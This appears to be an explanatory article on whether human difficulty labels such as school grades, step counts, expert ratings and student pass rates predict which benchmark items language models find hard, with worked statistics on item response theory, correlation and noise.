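# Whether human difficulty annotations predict what is hard for language models

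## What difficulty means and how it is measured

Researchers give large language models many of the tests that people take, such as school science exams, mathematics competitions and programming tasks. Most of these tests include some measure of how hard each problem is for a person, such as a grade level or the time an expert needs. Developers and researchers use these measures to describe what a model can do, choose its training data and predict what the next model will be able to do. This works only if roughly the same problems are hard for people and models.

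Human difficulty ratings can differ greatly from what language models find hard, as two multiple-choice questions from *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) show. The first, a third-grade question for children of eight or nine, asks what happens to a ball rolling along the ground when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The second, rated postgraduate, asks for the distinctive feature of high-power impulse magnetron sputtering, a technique for depositing thin films. Two large models from 2024, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, answered the ball question incorrectly and the sputtering question correctly. In a much larger pool of models, the ball question was in the hardest tenth of its test, and the sputtering question was in the easiest tenth of a different test.

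Models have improved a great deal since then, and the mismatch now appears on other problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In an example from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), the same model was shown a photograph of law journals in a library and asked, "Would two more white books fit on this shelf?" It answered no on all three attempts, although the books would fit in the existing gaps. The question is one of 522 about everyday images and video clips. On the full set, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* that people scored 93.1% and GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%.

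A single pair like this proves little, since anyone can find one in a large enough test. The question is whether human difficulty labels predict which items models fail across whole tests. An item is one question or task in a test. A human difficulty label is any indication of how hard an item is for people. There are five common kinds, and they record rather different things.

### What the human labels record

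A grade level records when a school system teaches or examines something, and it depends heavily on what a person must already have learned. The sputtering question is postgraduate material because it requires one fact that few people ever come across. But if a model's training data includes a large share of the world's technical writing, that fact probably appears in it many times.

Mathematics word problems are usually labelled for difficulty by step count, the number of steps in one author's written solution. A solution with ten easy additions gets a higher count than one that needs a single hard insight, and a terser author would lower the count by merging some of the additions.

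An expert rating is a prediction of difficulty, because the expert can judge an item without trying it or watching anyone else try it. The expert may simply mark an item easy, medium or hard, or may follow a published scheme. Bloom's taxonomy sorts questions by the kind of thinking they require, from remembering to evaluating, and Depth of Knowledge has four levels, from recall to extended thinking.

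A pass rate, the share of people who get an item right, comes from actual attempts, but it depends on who took the test. Only seven of 666 contestants had a perfect score at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, as InternetUA reported in *Наздогнав людей* (2026), and those contestants were already among the best young mathematicians in their countries. In the general population, the share would be close to zero. Carelessness also lowers pass rates. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) gave 315 elementary questions to four people each, without calculators or other tools. The answers were right 80.3% of the time, and a reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence.

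Most recent work on AI forecasting measures difficulty by completion time, a term that covers several quantities. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) brings together three of them. The evaluation group METR records how long a task takes someone with the right background but no knowledge of that particular task. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, has only four broad time bands, from under fifteen minutes to over four hours. Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, uses the time until the first human entrant in a competition solved each challenge. All three measures include reading, typing and waiting for programs to run, so a long task may be tedious rather than hard.

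Kordi and colleagues found no consistent correlation among the human difficulty measures they compared. Tasks that people finish quickly can be very hard for models. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on images that call for patient looking, such as a heap of tangled ropes where the task is to count the closed loops. People took about 34 seconds per item and got 96.1% right. They made no mistakes on the loop-counting items, while each of six leading models from mid-2026 scored zero out of five.

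### Measures from a single model

Model difficulty is how hard an item is for a given model or group of models, judged by their own results. For one model, the obvious measure is the success rate. Because a model's output varies from run to run, researchers give it the same item several times and calculate the share of correct answers. Kelly and colleagues used six attempts per item. If five of the six are right, the success rate is 83%. If four of those six attempts are drawn at random, at least one is certain to be right, but the chance that all four are right is only 33%. Whether the item counts as easy depends on which of these measures a user cares about, and the choice can change how models compare. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single attempts, but by 29.4 points when Kelly and colleagues required sixteen correct answers out of sixteen, over four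 versions of the same task.

A success rate also belongs to a model in a particular set-up, so a statement that an item is hard for a model is incomplete without the set-up. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games that come without instructions. In one of them, no leading model got past the first level under the official test software. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solves all six levels of that game once the software lets it keep its earlier reasoning and condense old material. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report a larger effect from a more elaborate set-up, in which models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happens on screen. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%. The model's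 weights, the numbers set by training, were the same throughout.

Loss and perplexity can be measured without having the model attempt the problem. The researcher feeds the model the correct answer and records the probability it assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities, and the perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives every token of the answer a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, as though the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Both numbers measure how improbable a text is under one model. This is related to difficulty but isn't the same thing, because a correct answer in odd wording can have a high perplexity even though the model would have solved the problem in its own words.

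Current models write out reasoning before they answer, so difficulty can also be measured as the smallest number of reasoning tokens with which a model solves an item at a chosen success rate. Finding this number requires running the item under several token limits, because a model without a limit can write far more than it needs. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, Gemini 4 Neon averaged 9,852 reasoning tokens per item at its highest setting and got 96.8% right. At its low setting, it averaged 787 tokens and got 96.9% right. The measure is undefined for items that a model can't solve at the chosen rate with any number of tokens. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to the maximum, the cost per item rose nearly a hundredfold, and accuracy on their visual tasks went from 2.4% to 10.6%.

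Difficulty can also be measured by how much training compute (the amount of arithmetic used to train a model) models need before they first solve an item. This requires a series of models, ideally of the same design at increasing sizes, and a rule for what counts as solved. Companies seldom publish the compute used to train their leading models, so observers often use release dates instead, but these also reflect better data, methods and test software.

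### Difficulty for a pool of models

The simplest measure for a pool is the share of its models that solve the item. Item response theory (IRT), a set of statistical methods from educational testing, goes a step further. It starts from a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each test-taker and a column for each item, and estimates an ability for every test-taker and a difficulty for every item at the same time. When the test-takers are language models, the difficulties owe nothing to human opinion. The one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, is

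P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0, which is one unit below its ability, and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2, which is one unit above. Each unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, or about 2.7.

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction, so analysts usually put zero at the average. A difficulty of 2 from one analysis therefore can't be compared directly with a difficulty of 2 from another. Kordi and colleagues fitted each test separately, so the labels "hardest tenth" and "easiest tenth" for the opening pair of questions refer to different scales. The firmer evidence is that the same two models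 failed one question and solved the other.

The two-parameter version lets items differ in discrimination, that is, in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

With a discrimination of 1, this is the Rasch formula. With a discrimination of 2, the model of ability 1 has an 88% chance on the item of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance on the item of difficulty 2. With a discrimination of 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%. With a discrimination of 0, every test-taker has a 50% chance, so the item can't be used to measure ability.

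*Lost in Benchmarks* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a richer, four-parameter version, which includes a floor for lucky guesses and a ceiling for items that even the best models sometimes miss. Adding parameters does not always help, because the same failure can then be explained in more than one way. When Kordi and colleagues tried the four-parameter version, items that no model had solved landed near the middle of the difficulty scale. The estimated ceiling for these items was very low, which accounted for the failures without high difficulty, so Kordi and colleagues went back to the Rasch model.

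If every model has answered every item, the Rasch model ranks the items in the same order as the share of models that solve them. It is useful when some results are missing, because an item might then look easy only because strong models happened to attempt it. Liu and colleagues worked with a table of results that was 51% full. The ranking is very stable when the pool of models is large. Kordi and colleagues had more than 4,000 models for each of their six main tests, and refitting with a random quarter, half or three quarters of them hardly changed the ranking. Models from the newer Qwen3 family, which were not used in the estimates, also did steadily worse as the items got harder.

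A stable average over a pool of models can still describe an individual model poorly. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) compared seven models on about a hundred programming tasks in unfamiliar code. The scores of the top two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a correlation of only 0.42 across tasks. They differed by 40 points or more on fourteen tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. *HumanVQA* (2026), a test of questions about images, has 518 items that at least 85% of people get right. All eleven strong models in the comparison solved 261 of these items. Two were missed by nine or more models, and the other 255 by one to eight models, so almost none of the items were easy for people but hard for models in general.

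Kelly and colleagues found more agreement between models. They wrote their items in families of four that shared the same logic and differed only slightly in names, order or layout. In one family about spatial relations, fifteen of eighteen models failed the same version, with 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three versions together produced eleven failures. A person grading the versions for difficulty would presumably have rated all four the same, so human labels would not have revealed this agreement.

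### Why a correlation can be low

Most studies of the question rank items by a human label and by model difficulty, then compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is −1 when one ranking reverses the other, 0 when they are unrelated, and 1 when they are identical. For example, suppose people rank five items 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and models rank the same items 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the sum of their squares is 4. When there are no ties, the formula is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n × (n² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. The correlation uses only the order of the items, so it suits labels like school grades, where the step from third to fourth grade need not equal the step from eleventh to twelfth. As a rough guide for bell-shaped data, a Spearman correlation of 0.5 means that the label puts two randomly chosen items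 in the same order as model difficulty does about two times in three.

Before concluding from a low value that people and models find different things hard, we need to rule out two more mundane explanations.

Range restriction is the fall in a correlation when the sample covers only a narrow band of difficulty. Suppose the correlation would be 0.7 over the full range of items. It would be about 0.44 in a sample with half the usual spread in the label, and about 0.24 with a quarter of the spread, although the underlying relationship is the same. This is common because test designers often remove easy items. The competition mathematics problems that Kordi and colleagues analyzed all come from Level 5, the hardest level in their source, which tends to weaken the correlation for any label. Model results can also vary too little. If a model scores 98% on a test, there are very few failures for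 any label to predict.

The other is noise in the labels. Statisticians describe it with reliability, which is the correlation one would get between two independent rounds of the same measurement. Noise shrinks a correlation by a known amount:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation is 0.7, the human label has a reliability of 0.5 and the model-side measure has a reliability of 0.9, the study will report a correlation of about 0.47, which is 0.7 times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent, and it is exact for Pearson correlation and approximate for Spearman's. With pools as large as the one Kordi and colleagues used, the model-side measure is close to noise-free. Their refits on part of the pool agreed with the full ranking at 0.998 or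 better, though this figure is somewhat inflated because each part belongs to the whole. The human label is usually the less reliable measure. If its reliability is 0.5, even a perfect underlying match could show up as a correlation of no more than 0.71.

Both problems are visible in the final version of the benchmark by Kelly and colleagues. They kept an item only if at least three of its four human testers solved it, so the difficulty label has only two values, three out of four and four out of four. Models did no better on the items that all four people solved (89%) than on those that three solved (93%). But if 80% of people can solve an item, the chance that all four testers solve it is 41%, the same as the chance that exactly three do. Which label such an item gets is close to a coin flip, so the label's failure to predict model accuracy is weak evidence that difficulty differs between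 people and models.

Noise and a narrow range usually pull correlations toward zero without changing their sign, so a clearly negative correlation is harder to explain away. Kelly and colleagues also compared human and model accuracy across nineteen task categories and found a Spearman correlation of −0.64. The human figures came from all 315 original items and the model figures from the 136 that reached the final benchmark, so only the order of the categories can be compared. People scored lowest on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, while counting objects in pictures was among people's best categories and models were weak at it. The main concern is how the items were selected, because every candidate had to make at least one of five models fail at least once in four tries. A picture of some coffee mugs may be enough to do that, but a writer may have to make a logic or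 arithmetic problem fiddly before any model fails, and fiddly problems lead people to make mistakes too. The reversal is probably real for items of this kind, but it is poor evidence about an ordinary sample of questions.

### Three separate questions

If a study has dealt with all this and reports a respectable correlation, it has shown that the difficulty label ranks items in roughly the right order for models. People often treat the result as the answer to two other questions as well.

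One of these is whether the label predicts a particular model's failures. Even a perfect difficulty ranking isn't enough for this, because where in the ranking the failures begin depends on the model's ability. Under the Rasch model, a language model has a 50% chance of solving an item whose difficulty equals its ability, so even knowing both exactly doesn't help predict a single attempt at such an item. Kelly and colleagues found that, averaged over eighteen models, roughly half of the shortfall in reliability came from items that a model solved in some of its six attempts but not others. The other half came from items it never solved. A label has a fair chance of identifying the items a model never solves, but for the others it can at best give the probability of success.

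Even if a label predicts the order in which models will solve problems, it does not predict when they will solve them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve every game in the benchmark. The best verified score for a leading model was 0.51% at the launch in March 2026 and 7.78% by July, according to Zeng and colleagues. In November, ARC Prize's results page listed GPT-6.2 at 100%. The human label did not change during those eight months. Some of the rise came from the test software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model 62.7% under the standard set-up in September, while OpenAI's own announcement gives 99.9%. At the hard end of the human scale, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned all 42, according to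 Chen's *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). Based on human pass rates alone, one would have expected models to master the puzzle games long before the Olympiad.

A difficulty label can work well for one of these questions and poorly for another. For example, human completion time might rank the tasks in a narrow test poorly but still track models' progress across tasks that take people from a few seconds to many hours. Forecasts based on time horizons rely on the assumption that it does track progress over such a wide range. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

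## School grades, step counts and expert ratings on standard benchmarks

Kordi and colleagues made the largest comparison of human difficulty labels with model difficulty. They used existing results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The leaderboard scored thousands of openly available models on the same tests. Kordi and colleagues collected the item-by-item results for six tests and compared the items' Rasch difficulties with whatever labels each test had, such as school grades or step counts. They also included question length in words and answer length in characters, because people often assume that longer problems are harder.

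| Test | Items | Models | Spearman correlations with model difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 1,170 | 5,611 | Weakly positive for grade level, Bloom level, Depth of Knowledge and expert rating |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 1,319 | 5,870 | 0.49 for step count |
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,324 | 4,437 | −0.08 for step count, 0.56 for answer length |
| MMLU-Pro (questions in many academic subjects) | 12,032 | 4,359 | Near zero or negative for most measures, including −0.28 for answer length |
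| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 5,250 | 4,354 | 0.42 for question length |
| MuSR (questions about long stories) | 756 | 4,433 | −0.13 for answer length |

Most of the correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3. When Kordi and colleagues plotted school level against model difficulty for ARC and MMLU-Pro, the items at each level were spread almost evenly from the easiest tenth to the hardest. They concluded that what makes a task hard for language models differs from what people consider hard.

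Some of these correlations are less solid than others. Kordi and colleagues give the 0.56 for answer length in MATH as the highest in the study, but in an appendix they leave it out of the moderate correlations and describe the correlation with answer length as consistently negative. The 0.42 for BBH may mostly reflect differences between its tasks. BBH mixes short items such as "( not True ) and True and False is", which was in the easiest tenth, with paragraph-long puzzles, so length will correlate with difficulty if the puzzles happen to be harder. The −0.28 for MMLU-Pro may have a similar cause, since questions that require a calculation usually have a short number as the answer.

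Two of the mismatched items show how a grade level can be a poor guide to difficulty. An eighth-grade ARC question asks for a possible harm from building a dam, and the answer is that it stops sediment from flowing downstream. A college-level MMLU-Pro question asks what class of enzyme moves a nitrogen group from one molecule to another. The answer is a transferase, so this is nearly a vocabulary question. Both questions were in the easiest tenth of their tests.

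The hardest tenth included a high-school question from MMLU-Pro about how many voters a pollster must survey to estimate a vote share to within 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The usual formula gives 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.025)², or 1,536.64, and since the sample must be at least that large, the answer is 1,537. But 1,536 is also one of the ten options, so a model could use the right method, do the arithmetic correctly and still get the question wrong by rounding down. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got it wrong, though Kordi and colleagues do not report which options the models chose.

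Many students would presumably choose 1,536 too, and the high-school label doesn't account for the trap in the options. The item may well be hard for both people and models, in which case grade level is a poor measure of its difficulty for both. A weak correlation with grade level is therefore rather indirect evidence that people and models find different things hard.

### Step counts in GSM8K and MATH

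Step count predicted model difficulty fairly well in GSM8K, with a correlation of 0.49, and not at all in MATH. The steps in GSM8K are all much alike, so it makes sense that problems with more steps are harder. One problem says that 40% of Scotland's 220 castles are ruins and half of the ruins are unmanned, and asks how many ruins are unmanned. The solution has two steps, 0.40 × 220 = 88 and 88 / 2 = 44, and the problem was in the second-easiest tenth. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will solve 90% of two-step problems and 66% of eight-step problems.

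A single step in MATH can be anything from a subtraction to a clever substitution, so one would expect a weaker correlation. But the −0.08 also reflects the restriction to Level 5, the hardest of MATH's five levels.

The problems were selected by level, but the label being tested is step count, so this differs slightly from ordinary range restriction. A problem can be in Level 5 because its solution is long or because it needs an unusual idea. Level 5 problems with short solutions are therefore mostly ones that need an unusual idea, and those could be as hard for models as the ones with long solutions. This kind of selection can reduce a correlation to zero or even make it negative, which ordinary range restriction can't do.

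A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that over all five levels, step count has a correlation of 0.25 with model difficulty and 0.5 with level, and that model difficulty has a correlation of 0.6 with level. The formula for a partial correlation gives the relationship between step count and model difficulty when level is held fixed:

(0.25 − 0.5 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.5²) × (1 − 0.6²)) = −0.07

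This is almost exactly what Kordi and colleagues found. The −0.08 shows only that step count doesn't help rank problems that are all rated very hard. Step count could still be moderately useful over the whole of MATH, although the real correlations over all five levels could be quite different from these.

Selection can't explain everything about these items, though, because answer length had a correlation of 0.56 on the same 1,324 problems, if that number is right. More steps usually mean a longer solution, so it would be odd if solution length predicted difficulty well and step count didn't predict it at all. "Answer" may instead mean the final result. A long algebraic expression gives a model more chances than a whole number does to make a mistake or to write the result in a form that the grading program rejects.

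### Ratings of mathematics problems

Mathematics ratings predict what is hard for language models better when the sample includes easy problems. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) fitted a two-parameter IRT model to results on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems from all five levels, from 140 language models released between July 2023 and September 2025. They measured difficulty as the log odds that a language model of ability zero fails the item, which is discrimination × difficulty in the notation of the previous section.

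Median difficulty rose from Level 1 to Level 5 overall and broadly within each subject, with exceptions at Level 1 in geometry and Level 3 in intermediate algebra. The spread of difficulties also grew with the level, so a Level 5 rating predicts an individual problem's difficulty less precisely than a Level 1 rating does. This fits the weak results on Level 5 alone. Much of the useful information in the rating comes from comparing distant levels, which a sample from a single level doesn't allow.

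A second set of ratings follows a difficulty scale from Art of Problem Solving, an American organization that teaches competition mathematics. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 35 models on 2,000 problems from DeepMath, a large collection of hard mathematics problems rated on this scale. Accuracy ranged from 13% for Mistral 7B to 95% for QwQ-32B. The average accuracy at each level tended to fall as difficulty rose, with a Spearman correlation of −0.52.

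The −0.52 is not comparable with the results from Kordi and colleagues, though it looks better than most of them, because it is a correlation across levels, and there seem to have been only ten. Li and colleagues also report Kendall's coefficient, which is the number of pairs of levels in one order minus the number in the other, divided by the total number of pairs. Their value is −0.5111, or −23/45. Ten levels make 45 pairs, so average accuracy fell as the rating rose in 34 pairs and rose with it in 11. If ratings and accuracy were unrelated, ten data points would still give a Spearman correlation at least this far from zero about one time in eight.

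The correlation across the 2,000 individual problems is more informative. The rating had a correlation of 0.34 with both the models' error rate and the IRT difficulty. The standard error is about 0.02, so the relationship clearly exists. When two problems have different ratings, the one rated harder is harder for the models a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation would probably be higher in a sample with more easy problems, since DeepMath is deliberately difficult.

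It is less clear whether people or a model assigned these ratings. Li and colleagues mention that researchers now use language models to assign ratings on the Art of Problem Solving scale, and DeepMath's roughly 103,000 problems would be a lot to rate by hand. If a model did assign them, the 0.34 partly measures how well one model predicts which problems are hard for other models, and ratings from people could produce a higher or lower figure.

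Li and colleagues also provide some evidence that part of a problem's difficulty for models depends on its wording, which no rating of the underlying problem could capture. They trained a model to rewrite problems so that other models would fail them more often, then selected the rewrites that changed only wording, numbers or irrelevant detail. In one, "twice as many right-handed players as left-handed players" became R = 2L, and the answer was still 36. Qwen2.5 72B solved the original but not the rewrite. The rewrites lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 68.6% on problems that had been easy for models, and from 62.5% to 43.8% on hard ones.

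An expert would presumably give both versions of such a problem the same rating. However, Li and colleagues assumed without testing that the versions were equally hard for people, and some people also do worse when a problem is put into symbols. The rewriting model was rewarded for finding versions that would be harder for models, so ordinary changes in wording probably affect models less than these rewrites did.

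### Grades and expert ratings outside mathematics

Outside mathematics, the labels are often too coarse to produce a high correlation. MMLU-Pro's school-level label has only two values, high school and college, and many items have neither. Even if every college item were harder for models than every high-school item, the Spearman correlation could not reach 1, because the label doesn't rank items within each group. The highest possible value is approximately √(3 × p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of labelled items in one group. This is 0.87 if the groups are equal and 0.52 if one group has a tenth of the items. Coarse labels can't explain correlations near zero or below, because the correlation would still be clearly positive if college items were usually harder for models.

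ARC is a better test because its items have several kinds of labels. The benchmark comes with grade levels, and Peter Hase and colleagues (2024) added a Bloom level, a Depth of Knowledge level and an expert rating of easy, medium or hard. All these labels had weak positive correlations with the difficulties that Kordi and colleagues estimated.

Noise in the labels is unlikely to be hiding a strong relationship, because the ratings would have to be very unreliable to do so. Even if the expert ratings had a reliability of only 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.3 would imply a true one of about 0.42. ARC covers a limited range of school science, so grade level might predict difficulty better in a test that ran from primary school to university. For the kinds of question in ARC, though, Kordi and colleagues seem right to conclude that neither the grade nor an expert's opinion is much use for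 predicting which items are hard for models.

Errors in the answer key could also explain a mismatch, because an item with the wrong key looks hard for every model that answers it correctly. Hase and colleagues were also concerned with this kind of noise, and Ai2's account of their work, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data*, argues that easy training data can be the better choice partly because hard data is noisier. Kordi and colleagues checked the hardest tenth of each test for mislabelled items and found no systematic problem. They found five in GSM8K, less than 4% of its hardest tenth and far too few to explain the results.

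A model that fails 1% of GSM8K has about thirteen failures, and the five mislabelled items could be more than a third of them. As models approach a perfect score, a growing share of their remaining failures may come from wrong labels rather than from difficulty for people or models.

### Whether thousands of models are thousands of test-takers

The main strength of the study by Kordi and colleagues is its large number of models, but many of them are closely related. Anyone could submit a model to the leaderboard, and a large share of the entries were fine-tunes, which are existing models that someone has trained a little further. Hundreds of fine-tunes of one Llama model will tend to miss the same items, but the Rasch model treats each as an independent test-taker.

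Survey statisticians use a formula that applies here. If n test-takers come in families of size m, and r is the correlation between the answers of two members of a family, the sample is equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent test-takers. For example, 4,400 models in 44 families of a hundred, with r at 0.5, would be equivalent to only about 87 independent models. The refits on random parts of the pool agreed almost perfectly with the full ranking, but they can't detect this problem because a random quarter of the models contains the same families in about the same proportions.

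Eighty-seven independent test-takers would be enough to estimate item difficulty reliably. If about half of them solve a typical item, the standard error of its difficulty is about 1 / √(87 × 0.25), or 0.21. If the true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1, the reliability of the estimates is about 0.96, and the noise would lower a correlation with human labels by only about 2%. So similarity among the test-takers does not explain why the correlations are low.

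The mix of models in the pool affects which models the difficulty ranking describes. If one family supplies a third of the pool, its particular weaknesses count for a third of the result. Li and colleagues found that the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.34 to 0.28 when they estimated difficulty from the eleven Qwen models alone. They attribute the fall to the small number of models, but it could also reflect weaknesses that Qwen models share and other models lack.

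The choice of models can also raise the agreement with people. Kordi and colleagues report that Mucong Ding's team, which built the benchmark Easy2Hard-Bench in 2024, searched for the subset of models whose difficulty ranking best matched human judgments. Searching so many possible subsets is bound to turn up some extra agreement by luck. This may be a reasonable way to make human-like difficulty labels, but the resulting agreement is not evidence that the same things are hard for models in general as for people.

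The software that estimates IRT difficulty may also be slow or unreliable. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four estimation methods recovered known values from simulated data. The simulations took realistic item properties and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks and generated right and wrong answers under three common IRT models. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical methods could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable results about items and model rankings when there were few models or when their abilities did not follow a bell curve. Abilities on a leaderboard full of fine-tuned models probably form clusters instead, so the faster methods could be unreliable there.

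Kordi and colleagues used variational inference, one of the fast methods, through a program called py-irt. Qu and colleagues found in simulations that py-irt was clearly less accurate than the alternatives, and left it out of their analysis of real benchmarks.

These findings do little damage to the correlations in the table, because Qu and colleagues tested the two-parameter version and Kordi and colleagues used the Rasch model, which ranks items by the share of models that solve them if no results are missing. The reason lies in the part of the log-likelihood (the quantity that the software maximizes) that involves a given item:

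−difficulty × (number of correct answers) − Σ log(1 + exp(ability − difficulty))

where the sum runs over all the models. The only thing in this expression that comes from the item's own results is the number of correct answers, so one could get the same ranking by counting. The results from Li and colleagues bear this out. Human ratings had a correlation of 0.336 with the plain error rate and 0.342 with the IRT difficulty.

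One example that Li and colleagues use to show the value of IRT is doubtful. Two problems were each solved by 13 of the 35 models but received difficulties of 0.599 and 0.778. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to four high-ability models that solved the first problem and missed the second. But a Rasch model fitted to the 35 models would give both problems the same difficulty, because it makes no difference which models solved an item. Li and colleagues had also added 400 artificial test-takers, whose answers they generated from patterns in the real ones. The gap probably comes from those artificial answers or from approximation error, and small differences between published IRT difficulties are best ignored.

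A more serious limitation is that the leaderboard results come mostly from models of 2023 and 2024, and Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may shift as models improve. They checked newer models using two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, but limited every model they ran to 256 new tokens per answer. Solutions to Level 5 problems are often longer than that, so some of the decline in Qwen3's accuracy on the harder MATH items may come from answers that were cut off. Models that reason for thousands of tokens before they answer could have a rather different set of hard items, and we can't tell from the leaderboard data whether human labels predict those any better.

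## Exam questions that students have answered

School grades and expert ratings are opinions about how hard a question should be. Large exams, and some competitions such as the American Mathematics Competitions, offer better evidence because they have results from students who tried each question. *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations* (Fang, Oberski and Nguyen, 2025) describes how exam designers try out new questions on a representative sample of students, fit an IRT model to the answers and drop questions that fail to separate strong students from weak ones. AI benchmarks seldom go through this process. GSM8K's creators wrote that "a bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem", but they had not validated the test on a representative sample of students.

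Exam results also contain little noise. More than 300 medical students try each question on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). If true pass rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across questions, the measured rates have a reliability of about 0.96, so noise in the student data would barely lower a correlation.

Researchers have used these exams to test two claims. The first is that language models misjudge which questions are hard for students. The second is that different questions are hard for models than for students. Neither claim implies the other, since a teacher can know that pupils struggle with fractions without struggling with them herself. The second claim is the one that matters for predicting where models fail.

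### What models find hard in student exams

In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to 18 language models that had been further trained to follow instructions and had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Of the questions, 549 came from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government testing program, and covered reading, history and economics for grades 4, 8 and 12. Another 504 came from Cambridge reading exams for learners of English.

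The models had to reply with a single letter. Säuberli and colleagues recorded the probability of each letter, repeated this with the options in four orders and averaged the results. They treated a higher probability for the correct letter as a sign of an easier question. Large models put nearly all the probability on one option, so the researchers raised the temperature, which evens out the probabilities, until the spread of the models' answers matched the students' as closely as possible. They tuned the temperature on the same questions they used for the evaluation, so the results are a best case.

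They then compared the models with students in two ways. Classical test theory, the older approach to exam statistics, measures difficulty by the share of students who answer correctly, so the first comparison was a Pearson correlation between that share and the model's probability. The second comparison, for NAEP only, used a three-parameter IRT model to predict how a student of average ability (zero) would do:

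P(correct) = guessing + (1 − guessing) / (1 + exp(discrimination × difficulty))

For a question with a guessing floor of 0.25, a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 1, this gives 45%.

Agreement was strongest on the easiest Cambridge level, where correlations in the first comparison ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. It was weaker and less consistent elsewhere, and neither model size nor model family made a clear difference. Range restriction probably explains some of the weakness, because each correlation covers questions for a single grade or language level.

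In the IRT comparison, some models had significantly negative correlations on fourth-grade history, which would mean they were more confident on questions that students found harder. This is weak evidence of a reversal because the history scales for that grade have only 15 to 37 questions each. Even with 37 questions, chance alone produces a correlation beyond about ±0.32 one time in twenty. Säuberli and colleagues also found that the models resembled each other much more than they resembled students, so the same chance result could appear in many models at once.

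A model that must answer with one letter can't reason first. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) let 21 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5, reason step by step through questions from the USMLE, the Cambridge exams and both parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. They fitted a Rasch model to the models' right and wrong answers and computed the Spearman correlation between the resulting difficulty estimates and student difficulty. Separately, they asked each model to rate how hard each question was.

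| Exam | Questions | Models' own difficulty vs. students' | Models' ratings vs. students' difficulty (average model) | Hardest third for students: share that at least 90% of models solved | Same share for the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 667 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 70% | 78% |
| Cambridge reading | 793 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 22% | 42% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 26% | 56% |
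| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 32% | 66% |

The last column is calculated from the overall shares, so it is approximate. It shows that student results partly predict model results. In SAT mathematics, nearly all models solved two thirds of the easier questions but only one third of the hardest. Having only three SAT labels (easy, medium and hard) can't explain the modest correlations, since three equal groups would still allow a Spearman correlation of up to 0.94.

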